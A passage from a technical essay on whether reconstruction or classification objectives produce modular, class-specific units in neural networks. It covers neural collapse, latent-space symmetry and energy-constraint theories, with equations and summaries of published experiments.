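Suppose the label is "pointed" or "floppy", depending on whether ear shape is above or below its average. The three-bit code contains no information about the label, so a classifier that uses it does no better than chance. A code designed for the label needs only one bit. If the six-bit code is the optimal Gaussian code, the reconstructed ear shape still falls on the wrong side of the average one time in six.

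A linear autoencoder with two noise-free units also keeps lighting and background and drops ear shape, but for a different reason. It reproduces the first two exactly, which leaves the smallest error two units can achieve.

Real pixels are correlated, so reverse water-filling applies to combinations of them. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) restates the standard procedure, which first finds the uncorrelated directions of the data (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix) and then divides the bits among them. For two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the directions are their sum and their difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. At an error level of 0.25, the code describes only the sum. The procedure does not use the factors that generated the image. If two factors have equal variance,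 any two perpendicular mixtures of them work equally well.

Ignoring weak components altogether is particular to squared error. When *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) also requires reconstructions to be distributed like the originals, every component gets some bits.

### The same mismatch in photographs

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the high-variance part of real images is the part that identifies objects. They projected TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, onto either the directions with the most pixel variance or those with the least, and trained a classifier on each version. With the top directions, which held 90% of the variance, it reached 45% test accuracy. With the bottom directions, which held only 20%, it reached 55%. (The percentages add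 up to more than 100 because the two sets overlap.)

Images without backgrounds were an exception: the directions that mattered for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even when the latent representation had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. The mismatch grew with backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution. This fits the dog example, where lighting and background fill the latent capacity before ear shape is encoded.

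The order in which autoencoders learn features makes the problem worse. Balestriero and LeCun found that during training, deep autoencoders learned the directions of highest variance first and those of lowest variance far more slowly. In natural images, variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, and so does the speed of learning. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the autoencoder has learned the features that help classification.

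In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. With enough capacity, a layer trained for reconstruction can hold class information in usable form, but reconstruction alone does not ensure that it will.

All of this concerns what a layer contains and how easily a classifier can read it. Balestriero and LeCun did not measure single units. Their linear analysis uses squared error for both tasks, which helps separate the effect of the target from the effect of the loss, since the usual comparison changes both. The mismatch appears without cross-entropy, so it comes from what the target includes.

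*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for linear networks whose inputs contain irrelevant noise. With enough examples, a supervised network learns the same solution it would have learned from clean inputs. Even with unlimited examples, a reconstruction network does this only if the artificial distortions added in training resemble the noise closely enough. Here too, both networks minimise squared error. The paper also shows that when the noise is small, reconstruction needs less careful tuning than joint embedding, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image.

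Changing the reconstruction task can reduce the mismatch. Masked autoencoders receive only part of an image and reconstruct the rest, and Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74% with masking. They also prove that adding equal Gaussian noise in all directions makes no difference in the linear case. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) hid principal components of the image (its directions of variance) instead of square patches, and trained the network to predict them from the visible components. This improved classification on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and three medical datasets, although the loss was still a squared error.

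*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reconstruction is not a weak objective in general. It compares Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained on two billion images, with DINOv3, a leading model trained to predict representations instead of pixels. On indoor depth estimation with a frozen encoder, Pixio's error was 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3 and 0.465 for an earlier masked autoencoder. Pixio also matched or beat DINOv3 on 3D reconstruction and segmentation, though not on every driving benchmark. These tasks need local detail, which reconstruction keeps, and the main comparisons did not include whole-image classification. The results therefore show that reconstruction features can be excellent for some tasks, but they do not contradict the TinyImageNet result.

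Yang and colleagues also found that the most useful features of the earlier masked autoencoder appeared around the 20th of its encoder's 32 blocks. They suspect that the last encoder blocks did part of the decoding because the decoder was too weak. If so, comparing final encoder layers could mean comparing a classifier's features with units that are already reconstructing pixels.

### Neural collapse: from many units to a few dimensions

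Late in training, classifiers discard much of what their labels do not require. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. Across three architectures and seven datasets, four things happened together in the last hidden layer:

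- Images of the same class converged to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall centre, became equally long and equally far apart.
- The readout weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision came down to choosing the nearest class mean.

The geometry follows from a short calculation. Take $K$ vectors of length 1 that sum to zero, and let every pair have the same cosine $c$. Multiplying the sum by any one of the vectors gives $1 + (K-1)c = 0$, so

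$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1} .$$

The vectors sum to zero, so each one is determined by the others, and together they span only $K-1$ dimensions. Two classes lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two vectors is about 96 degrees, and the vectors span only nine dimensions of a 512-unit layer.

After complete collapse, a layer varies only with class, so every active unit is modular if class is the only factor listed or is independent of the others. The units need not be specific, however. Papyan and colleagues define the arrangement of class means only up to rotation and scale, so it can have any orientation in the layer.

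Two layers can represent four classes with the same geometry but different selectivity. In one layer, each of four units has activity 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. In the other, one unit is always 0 and the four classes have the activities (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) on the remaining three. Any two classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in both layers, so the class points form the same tetrahedron, and suitable readouts give identical probabilities. But each class-specific unit has a selectivity of 1, while each unit that is active for two of the four classes has a selectivity of 0.5.

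The exact arrangement also depends on the setting. Proofs of this geometry rest on explicit assumptions about penalties, features and the balance of classes (*The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, 2026). In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) analyse classifiers trained with squared error on one-hot labels, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They find that as the penalty on the readout's bias grows, the angles between the uncentred class means shrink from equal obtuse angles to right angles. Collapse also occurs with squared error, so it does not require cross-entropy.

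A layer with fewer than $K-1$ units cannot fit the full arrangement. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) derive the arrangements that replace it when a layer of $d$ units represents between $d+2$ and $2d$ classes. Their model assumes features and readout weights of fixed length. For six classes in four dimensions, the best arrangement is either two triangles in perpendicular planes or a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite points on a separate axis, depending on how strongly the softmax magnifies differences between scores. With $2d$ classes, each axis holds two classes at opposite ends. Classes may therefore have to share dimensions in a narrow classifier layer, much as kinds of variation share them in an autoencoder's bottleneck.

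### Collapse when the target is a number

A layer's features can shrink to a few dimensions even when the labels are not discrete. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict one to three continuous quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph or a car's speed and steering angle from a camera image. On all six datasets, the last-layer features collapsed to as many dimensions as there were targets, which meant a line for age and a plane for speed and steering angle.

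A two-class classifier also collapses to a line, but its training examples gather at two points, while those of the age-regression network spread out along the line. Comparing these two networks is cleaner than comparing an autoencoder with a classifier, because both keep very little of the image. The number of dimensions depends on how much information the target contains, and whether the target is a number or a class affects how examples are distributed within those dimensions. That distribution matters for specificity, because a unit whose activity varies along the line has two levels of activity in the classifier and a continuous range in the regression network.

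With two or more numerical targets, modularity is no longer automatic. When the features collapse onto a plane, a unit can track speed, steering angle or any weighted sum of the two. Andriopoulos and colleagues found that uncorrelated targets lead to perpendicular readout weights, but those weights can still point at any angle to the unit axes.

Collapse also occurs below the last layer. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, measured every layer of several regression networks and found that the features of the last few layers typically lay in a subspace with the same dimension as the target and aligned with the target. When some targets were redundant, the features occupied fewer dimensions than the target. A network predicting four runtime measurements of the same computation used roughly one dimension, and a network predicting ten targets generated from two underlying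 dimensions used about two.

Both groups needed weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, in addition to the squared error to produce this collapse. With too little weight decay, Rangamani and Unal's driving networks still predicted well, but their features did not collapse.

### Why an autoencoder does not collapse in the same way

An autoencoder is formally a regression network whose targets are its own inputs, but the regression result places no useful limit on the features in a narrow bottleneck. The result concerns a wide layer with few targets. Andriopoulos and colleagues used hidden layers with hundreds of units for at most three targets. An autoencoder for images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 targets and perhaps ten bottleneck units. The result would limit the features to 784 dimensions, when having ten units already limits them to ten.

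The bottleneck has the opposite problem, with too few dimensions to keep all the variation in the input. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents autoencoders as a remedy for collapse because a decoder can rebuild the input only if the representation keeps more than the class.

Another difference is that the collapse results describe layers near the output, whereas a deep autoencoder has a whole decoder between its bottleneck and the output pixels. The decoder's last hidden layer is a closer equivalent of the regression network's last layer.

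Redundant targets could be an exception. If a set of images varied in only three linear dimensions, a ten-unit bottleneck would have seven to spare, and by Rangamani and Unal's result weight decay might remove them. Photographs lack this redundancy because their variance falls steeply across successive dimensions but never reaches zero.

### Two lines of algebra

Whatever a layer keeps, its units can divide the information in many equivalent ways. Let $z$ be the activity of a layer, $A$ any invertible matrix, $W$ and $b$ the weights and biases of a linear decoder, and $V$ and $c$ those of a softmax readout. Then

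$$Wz + b = (WA^{-1})(Az) + b ,$$

$$\text{softmax}(Vz + c) = \text{softmax}\big((VA^{-1})(Az) + c\big) .$$

If the encoder outputs $Az$ instead of $z$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the network's output stays the same when the next layer's weights are multiplied by $A^{-1}$. The squared error and the cross-entropy therefore stay the same on every example. If the encoder's last step is linear, multiplying its final weights by $A$ changes its output from $z$ to $Az$. The decoder can be deep, as long as its first step is linear.

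Applied to the graded and rotated codes from the comparison of metrics, the argument is easy to check by hand. If a decoder computes $w_1 A + w_2 B$ from two units that hold the factors $A$ and $B$, it can compute the same thing from units that hold $A+B$ and $A-B$:

$$w_1 A + w_2 B = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}(A+B) + \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}(A-B) .$$

Modularity falls from 1 to 0 and neither loss changes.

The same freedom appears in exact solutions. Van Assel and colleagues solve the linear reconstruction problem and find that the best encoder includes an arbitrary invertible matrix, whose inverse appears in the decoder. The objective therefore determines a subspace but not the axes within it. Rangamani and Unal note that in regression without weight decay, any full-rank readout can fit the targets perfectly if the model treats the features as free variables. In classifiers, *Neural Collapse by Design*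 (2026) describes the special case in which $A$ multiplies every unit by the same number. The features grow, the readout weights shrink and the scores stay the same.

The symmetry does not extend to the output units, because each represents one pixel or one class score and the targets determine its meaning. An output score that responds to only one class therefore does not show whether classification makes hidden units specific.

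Deep networks can vary in more ways than the algebra describes. Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders had the same reconstruction error but differed greatly in how well a linear readout could classify the images. An invertible linear change of the bottleneck could not produce that difference.

### What breaks the symmetry

A preference for particular units has to come from something that acts on each unit separately, as activation functions often do. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative activity with zero, so a layer that ends in ReLU cannot represent $A-B$ directly when the difference is negative.

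Penalties break the symmetry to different degrees. A penalty on squared activity or squared weights rules out arbitrary stretching, but rotation leaves it unchanged, and a rotation is enough to mix two factors completely. Weight decay can therefore cause collapse without aligning the collapsed features with single units. Van Assel and colleagues' constraint on joint embedding, which requires units to be uncorrelated and of equal size, also allows any rotation. A penalty on absolute activity, however, depends on the axes. For example, rotating the activity pattern (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the total absolute activity from 1 to 1.41.

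A squared penalty can also depend on the axes if the units cannot be negative. In the four-class example, the total squared activity over the classes is 4 for the class-specific layer and 6 for the layer whose units respond to two classes each. If negative activity were allowed, shifting each unit's average activity to zero would reduce both totals to 3. In this example, the cross-entropy and the squared penalty favour the class-specific units when combined with the non-negativity constraint, although neither does so alone.

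Independent noise of a fixed size in every unit also rules out free rescaling, because it makes amplifying the signal useful. But the distribution of the noise stays the same under any rotation if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all units, though not if its strength differs between units.

The effect of quantisation, which rounds each unit to a few levels, depends strongly on the axes. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each take the values $-1$ and $1$, and each unit can store only whether its activity exceeds a threshold. Two units that hold $A$ and $B$ can distinguish all four combinations, but two that hold $A+B$ and $A-B$ cannot, whatever the thresholds. Each of the latter takes the values $-2$, 0, 0 and 2 over the four combinations, so it can only separate one combination from the other three.

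Breaking the symmetry makes some axes better than others, but the best axes may not line up with the factors. Whether they do depends on the constraint and on which combinations of factor values occur in the data.

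## Theory: the constraints that give each factor its own units

A network trained to reproduce continuous quantities can still have modular units. If unit activity cannot be negative, and large activity and large weights are both penalized, the network that reproduces several continuous factors with the lowest total penalty often gives each factor its own units. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear networks with independent factors in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. Dorrell and colleagues then worked out exactly which datasets it holds for. Both groups took the constraints from neuroscience, because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and firing uses energy. In ordinary networks, ReLU units and weight decay impose similar constraints.

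### The cost of staying above zero

Take two uncorrelated factors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with an average of zero. A mixed unit computes

$$z = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + b .$$

The bias $b$ must be large enough to keep $z$ from going negative on any example, and a larger bias only increases the energy. The best choice is therefore $b = -\min(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2)$, where the minimum is over the whole dataset.

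The unit's average squared activity is its variance plus $b^2$. Suppose two modular units, $w_1 f_1 + b_1$ and $w_2 f_2 + b_2$, replace it, each with the smallest bias that works. Since the factors are uncorrelated, the variances of the two new units add up to the variance of the old one. The mixed unit therefore has a lower average squared activity than the two modular units combined if $b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$, and a higher one if $b^2 > b_1^2 + b_2^2$.

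Suppose both weights are positive and some example has both factors at their lowest values. The mixed unit then needs $b = b_1 + b_2$, and its squared bias exceeds the modular total by $2 b_1 b_2$. If the two factors never reach their lowest values together, a smaller bias is enough and mixing can save energy.

A network still needs at least two units to recover two factors, so the comparison is between ways of spreading a given amount of signal over a layer. Without the weight penalty, the network could shrink all its activity towards zero and compensate with very large readout weights. Dorrell and colleagues show that for a given strength of encoding, the readout weights are smallest when the factors' patterns of activity across the layer are perpendicular. Modular patterns are always perpendicular because they share no units, but some mixed patterns are perpendicular too. The weight penalty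 therefore never disfavours modularity, and the penalty due to the biases determines which axes the factors align with. If negative activity were allowed, no unit would need a bias, and rotating the layer would again leave the total penalty unchanged.

### Which combinations of values occur

Dorrell and colleagues turn this comparison into an exact condition. With both factors measured from their averages, it reads

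$$\Big(\min_i \big[w_1 f_1^{(i)} + w_2 f_2^{(i)}\big]\Big)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 \langle f_1 f_2 \rangle \;>\; \Big(w_1 \min_i f_1^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \Big(w_2 \min_i f_2^{(i)}\Big)^2 .$$

The index $i$ runs over the examples, and the angle brackets denote an average over them. The left side is the squared bias of the mixed unit plus a correction for correlation, and the right side is the sum of the squared biases of the two modular units. The sign of each factor is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best layer is fully modular if the inequality holds for every pair of nonzero weights, and at least partly mixed if it fails for any pair. The theorem assumes that the layer has more units than factors, the units are linear in the factors, and the network reproduces the factors exactly. The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

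For example, let both weights be 1 and let the factors be spread uniformly over the square from −1 to 1. The lowest value of $f_1 + f_2$ is −2 and the covariance is zero, so the left side is 4 and the right side is $1 + 1 = 2$. The left side is also larger for other weights, because $(|w_1| + |w_2|)^2$ is always larger than $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the units are modular.

Removing every example in which the absolute value of $f_1 + f_2$ exceeds 1 cuts off two opposite corners of the square. Each factor still reaches −1, so the right side stays at 2. But the lowest value of $f_1 + f_2$ is now −1 and the covariance is −5/36, so the left side drops to $1 - 10/36 \approx 0.72$ and some units mix the two factors.

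| | Full square | Two corners removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of $f_1 + f_2$ | −2 | −1 |
| Covariance | 0 | −0.14 |
| Left side | 4 | 0.72 |
| Right side | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared activity of one mixed unit | 4.67 | 1.28 |
| Average squared activity of two modular units | 2.67 | 2.56 |

In this example, smaller cuts leave the units modular as long as they remove only sums beyond about ±1.45. Dorrell and colleagues give a geometric version of the test that explains why. The minima and covariances of the factors define an ellipse, and the units are modular if the smallest convex shape around the data contains that ellipse. For the full square, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which touches the sides but leaves space in the corners.

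Dorrell and colleagues call factors range independent when every extreme value of one occurs together with every extreme value of the other, and they prove that such factors always get separate units, even if they are correlated. Suppose two factors each take the values −1 and 1 and agree in 90% of examples. Their covariance is 0.8, so they are strongly dependent. The inequality still holds for the weights 1 and −1, with $4 - 1.6 = 2.4$ on the left and 2 on the right.

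In the exact theory, a single example can supply a missing corner because the network must reproduce every example perfectly, but real networks are allowed some error. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with four examples at the corners of a square, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. When errors were penalized heavily enough, the units were modular. When the penalty was lower, the network reproduced the rare example badly and mixed the factors. In practice, then, a combination must occur often enough for the network to reproduce it well.

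### How far the proof reaches

Dorrell and colleagues' linear network receives the factors themselves, but an image autoencoder receives pixels. Whittington and colleagues partly address this difference by giving the network linear mixtures of the factors to reconstruct. Their proof requires the factors to change the observations in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. Random mixing into many observations nearly meets this requirement, but photographs generally don't, since lighting changes far more pixels than the shape of a dog's ears. For unequal effects, Whittington and colleagues argue plausibly, but do not prove, that a small weight penalty still leads to modular units.

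The other restriction is that the units must be linear in the factors. The published theorem omitted this assumption, and a corrected version shows that the theorem is false without it. The counterexample has two factors, uniform from −1 to 1, and four units. One unit equals the positive part of $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, another equals the magnitude of its negative part, and the other two do the same for $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. No unit needs a bias, because one member of each pair is zero whenever the other is active. A linear readout recovers both factors by subtraction. The average squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights, yet every unit responds to both factors.

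No non-negative code with readout weights of that size can do better than 2/3. Splitting $f_1$ and $f_2$ into positive and negative parts gives a modular code that also has an energy of 2/3. For units this flexible, the energy is therefore the same for a modular code and a rotated one, just as the bare loss was. The theorems explain why linear units separate factors, but we need experiments to determine whether nonlinear networks do so.

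### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on random mixtures of six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. In a linear network with one hidden layer and continuous targets, the units separated the six factors when activity could not go negative and both activity and weights were penalised. Removing any one of these three constraints produced units that mixed factors. Linear and deep nonlinear autoencoders behaved the same way. The supervised networks minimised squared error and the autoencoders minimised a cross-entropy on each output, so the separation did not depend on which of the two losses was used.

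When a supervised network with five hidden layers was given cubed inputs, its early layers were mixed and its later layers were modular. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the early layers cannot be linear in the factors because they have to undo the nonlinear distortion. A difference between one layer of a classifier and one layer of an autoencoder could therefore reflect how far each layer is from the output.

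Dorrell and colleagues tested the role of the data by keeping the network fixed and changing which combinations of factors the data included. In linear autoencoders, removing one critical example turned a modular layer into a mixed one. Across many generated datasets, their inequality predicted which layers would mix, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

They then repeated the comparison in nonlinear networks, including the one described earlier that reports a lit pixel's region and its position within that region. This network had 25 hidden units and minimised squared error. Removing combinations from one corner of the table of regions and positions made the units mix the two factors, although removing a single combination did not. Removing combinations along the diagonals left the units modular, even when the cut reached the outermost point in each corner. Duplicating examples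 on the diagonal, which correlates the factors without removing any combinations, also reduced modularity much less than cutting a corner. The constrained network separated the factors with one-hot outputs too, so the numerical form of the target was not essential.

An autoencoder with six latent units, trained to reproduce three continuous factors, showed the same pattern. So did an image autoencoder trained on 12,288 naturalistic pictures with six known factors. Its 12 latent units were quantised instead of non-negative, so each could take only ten values, and training penalised the network's weights heavily. Rounding each unit separately makes the choice of axes matter, and the small number of values limits what a unit can hold, much as the activity penalty does. Dorrell and colleagues consider the two methods closely related. The image result is the most relevant to autoencoders in general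 because the network had to find the factors in pixels. However, every unit was strongly constrained, so the result cannot show what an unconstrained autoencoder would do.

Recurrent networks, which carry activity from one moment to the next, provide a further test with continuous targets. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two cosine waves. When one frequency was twice the other, individual units encoded both waves. The slower wave reaches −1 only when the faster one is at +1, so the two are never at their lowest together. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, every combination of values eventually came up, and each unit encoded only one wave. Another network had to output its own position and its distance and direction from a reward. Its units stayed modular as rooms with fixed reward locations became more common, and mixed the two kinds of information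 only when every room had fixed reward locations.

All these experiments kept the objective fixed and changed the constraints or the data. They show that networks trained on continuous objectives can have modular units, and that missing combinations of factors in the data can cause units to mix factors. However, most of the networks were small, and the experimenters knew the factors in advance.

### Applying the condition to classes

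Whittington and colleagues treat categories separately, because only one category is present at a time. The inequality of Dorrell and colleagues shows what this changes. Neither paper carries out the following calculation, but it is short. Represent $K$ equally common classes by $K$ indicators, each equal to 1 when its class is present and 0 otherwise. Measured from its average, an indicator has a minimum of $-1/K$, and any two have a covariance of $-1/K^2$. For a unit that adds up $k$ of the indicators, with $k$ smaller than $K$, the two sides are

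$$\frac{k^2}{K^2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{K^2} = \frac{k}{K^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k \cdot \frac{1}{K^2} = \frac{k}{K^2} .$$

The two sides are equal, so the theorem does not decide the case. (For the sum of all $K$ indicators the inequality fails, but that sum is always 1 and gives the readout no information.) The tie occurs because two classes never occur together, so one unit that fires for three classes uses exactly as much energy as three units that fire for one class each.

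Layers with the same total energy can differ in the readout weights they need. Suppose there are three classes and three units. In one layer, each unit has activity 1 for its own class. In the other, each unit has activity 0.71 for two of the three classes, which makes the total energy the same. A linear readout without a bias recovers the class indicators from the first layer with squared weights that add up to 3, but needs a total of 4.5 for the second, because its class patterns are closer together. Whittington and colleagues prove more generally that if units are non-negative and the size of the readout weights is fixed, the layer with the least activity has at most one category per unit. The proof assumes equally common categories and a readout target that treats them all alike.

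The same constraints therefore produce different kinds of units for different data, even without a classification objective. The best linear unit for a continuous factor rises steadily over the whole range, so it is modular but not specific, whereas the best unit for a set of categories fires for one category, so it is highly specific.

Whittington and colleagues checked the second case with an autoencoder that had a deep encoder, ten latent units and a linear decoder. They trained it on six vectors, one for each category, with no labels to predict. With the constraints in place, each category got its own units. This is direct evidence that reconstruction can produce class-specific units, but the case is extreme because the data had no variation within a category and nothing else to encode.

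A penalty on the sum of absolute activity, often called a sparsity penalty, also separated the six categories but not independent continuous factors, because it favours codes in which most units are near zero, such as one-hot patterns. For two factors spread uniformly from −1 to 1, rotating the units by 45 degrees lowers the average total absolute activity from 1 to 0.94, so the penalty is slightly lower for the mixed code. Adding non-negativity does not fully solve the problem. Dorrell and colleagues show that for range-independent factors, a penalty on the sum of non-negative activity guarantees only a tie between the separated and mixed codes, because the biases add up. Penalties that grow faster, such as the squared penalty, do favour separation.

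### What a classifier recovers

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when the units of a classifier trained with cross-entropy match the factors behind its inputs. They assume that an unknown but invertible process turns the factors $f$ into the input, and that the class probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of the factors. They also assume that training reaches the global minimum of the loss on unlimited data.

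At that minimum, the network's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and the same holds for the log of the ratio between any two classes. Write $u_y$ for the readout weights of class $y$ and $w_y$ for the true weights that link the factors to that class. For any two classes $y$ and $y'$,

$$(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot z = (w_y - w_{y'}) \cdot f .$$

Each pair of classes adds one such equation. Together, these equations imply that the part of the layer the readout uses is a linear function of the factors, however nonlinear the mapping from factors to pixels is. This holds if the layer has at least as many units as there are independent directions in which the factors influence the class probabilities. With $K$ classes there are at most $K-1$ such directions, so a ten-class problem can reveal at most nine.

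An earlier paper, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024), reached the same kind of result under different assumptions. It assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and that the examples of each class cluster around a central direction. The proof begins with a task in which every training image is its own class and the network has to recognise altered copies of it, then extends to ordinary labels. In experiments, networks trained on simple classification tasks from a disentanglement benchmark recovered the factors up to a linear transformation, and stand-ins for factors could be linearly decoded from networks trained on ImageNet. The starting task also shows that a categorical target does not always let a network discard most of its input, because with one class per image the network must keep whatever distinguishes the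 images.

A difference in labels probably explains the apparent conflict between linear recovery and neural collapse, in which all images of a class converge to one point. In Zhou and Klindt's setting, class probabilities change gradually with the factors, so a network must track variation within a class to match them. In the experiments on collapse, every training image was assigned to one class with certainty, so variation within a class did not affect the target.

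Neither theorem about linear recovery guarantees that single units match single factors. The linear function can be any invertible mixture, and the choice of mixture doesn't affect cross-entropy or squared error. To get one factor per unit, Zhou and Klindt add the same constraints that work for reconstruction. The units cannot be negative, and among all networks with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the least squared activity. They also fix the layer's average variance within a class, which prevents activity from shrinking to zero, and assume exactly as many units as factors.

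The factors need special properties too. Each class produces non-negative factors that vary independently within the class and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. All classes are equally common, and the product of their exponential rates is the same for every class. Under these assumptions the layer is $z = Af$, where no entry of $A$ is negative. The average square of an exponential variable is exactly twice its variance, which gives

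$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2 = 2C + \sum_j \sum_{i \neq i'} A_{ji} A_{ji'}\, \mathbb{E}[f_i f_{i'}] ,$$

where $C$ is the fixed variance within classes and $j$ runs over the units. The double sum contains only products of non-negative numbers, and it is zero only if each unit responds to a single factor. A unit that adds two non-negative factors pays extra whenever both are present, much as the mixed unit in the linear autoencoder pays for its larger bias.

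Zhou and Klindt tested this with synthetic data, using ten random seeds per condition. They compared spherical and exponential factors, each with a linear and a ReLU output layer. All four combinations recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear transformation, but only exponential factors with ReLU units gave one factor per unit. Convergence was slow, although weight decay sped it up. Moderate departures from the exponential shape, from independence within classes and from the condition on the rates only slightly reduced the alignment between factors and units. Letting the factors go negative reduced it substantially.

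The paper offers the theorem as a possible explanation of "grandmother cells", which goes a little beyond the result. The theorem yields a unit proportional to a factor, so the unit is exactly as specific as the factor. If the factor is the presence of a particular face, the unit will look like a grandmother cell, but if the factor is brightness, the unit will respond to most images. Neither response depends directly on class membership.

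Zhou and Klindt also looked for evidence of the theory in existing networks. If different networks recover the same factors, a unit that is easy to interpret in one should have a close match in another. In all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, a unit's interpretability predicted how good its best match was. The relation was weaker in three language models, and in recordings from two macaques it was positive but not statistically significant. These results only weakly support an account based on classification, because one of the vision models, DINOv2, learned without labels.

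### Fewer units than factors

Both sets of theorems about single units require at least as many units as factors, but a narrow bottleneck usually has fewer. For classifiers, Zhou and Klindt prove that if the layer has fewer units than the class probabilities require, the best encoder is in general nonlinear. A linear encoder must ignore at least one direction in the space of factors, so moving along that direction changes the true probabilities but not the predictions. A nonlinear encoder can reduce the resulting error. Their experiment used eight relevant directions and layers of two to ten units. With fewer than eight units, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one, and with eight or more, both were nearly perfect. A narrow classifier can therefore distort continuous factors even though its loss would favour linear recovery in a wider layer.

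If only a few factors are present at a time, a layer can represent more factors than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. Take three non-negative factors, of which at most one is active in any example, and two units. Assign the factors directions 120 degrees apart:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

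Unit 1 responds to all three factors and unit 2 to two of them, so neither is modular. But a decoder with ReLU outputs can reproduce the factors perfectly. It takes the dot product of the activity with each factor's direction. The result is correct for the active factor and negative for the other two, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Superposition is therefore as compatible with reconstruction as with classification. A poor modularity score in a narrow layer may reflect the number of units and the sparsity of the factors, whatever the objective.

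Zhou and Klindt analyse superposition in classifiers whose labels depend on many sparse factors through a smaller number of linear measurements. Suppose at most $k$ factors are active at once, and every nonzero combination of at most $2k$ factors gives at least one nonzero measurement. Two different sets of factor values then produce different measurements, because their difference involves at most $2k$ factors. If the layer has at least as many units as there are measurements, a network at the minimum of the loss preserves these differences. A decoder that selects the sparsest factor values consistent with the mixed units can then recover every factor.

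In their simulations, a sparse decoder that had access to the true factors during fitting recovered them almost perfectly. An ordinary linear decoder explained only a fraction of the variance, roughly equal to the ratio of measurements to factors. A method that had to discover the factors without supervision did less well than the sparse decoder. Its average correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time and fell as more became active. Sparse autoencoders, whose units can be very specific, work on the same principle, so this decline suggests that they should also recover factors less accurately when many are active together.

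### Noise that depends on the axes

In a variational autoencoder, each latent unit has its own noise level, and training balances reconstruction accuracy against a penalty on the latent distribution. In the linear case, this makes the loss depend on how the axes are oriented. Suppose the assumed pixel noise has variance 1, and changing a unit by 1 moves the image by a distance $d$. At the best noise level, the unit's noise and the associated penalty add $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + d^2)$ bits to the loss. Two units that move the image in perpendicular directions with $d^2 = 9$ and $d^2 = 1$ together add 2.16 bits. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes $d^2 = 5$ for both and raises the total to 2.58 bits.

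This pressure aligns units with the directions of pixel variance, which may not match the factors. If two factors affect the pixels equally strongly, with $d^2 = 5$ each, every rotation requires 2.58 bits, so the pressure no longer favors any particular alignment. This fits earlier work, cited by Whittington and colleagues, which concluded that ordinary variational autoencoders separate factors only if the data happen to have a suitable bias.

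Whittington and colleagues made each latent unit's average activity non-negative by passing it through a ReLU. On a benchmark of simple three-dimensional scenes with six factors, this raised the mutual information gap of a standard variational autoencoder, and penalising the decoder's weights also helped. Results were similar on a second benchmark. But the gap measures compactness, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the units became more modular.

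Noise can also favour modular networks if it grows with activity. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*) trained networks to compute four continuous outputs from four inputs, where each output was a random nonlinear function of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and were trained to minimise squared error. During training, every hidden unit received noise with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's activity. The connections split into four separate groups, one for each input, when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but mixed the inputs when the noise had constant variance ($\alpha = 0$).

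For one hidden layer, the extra squared error due to the noise is

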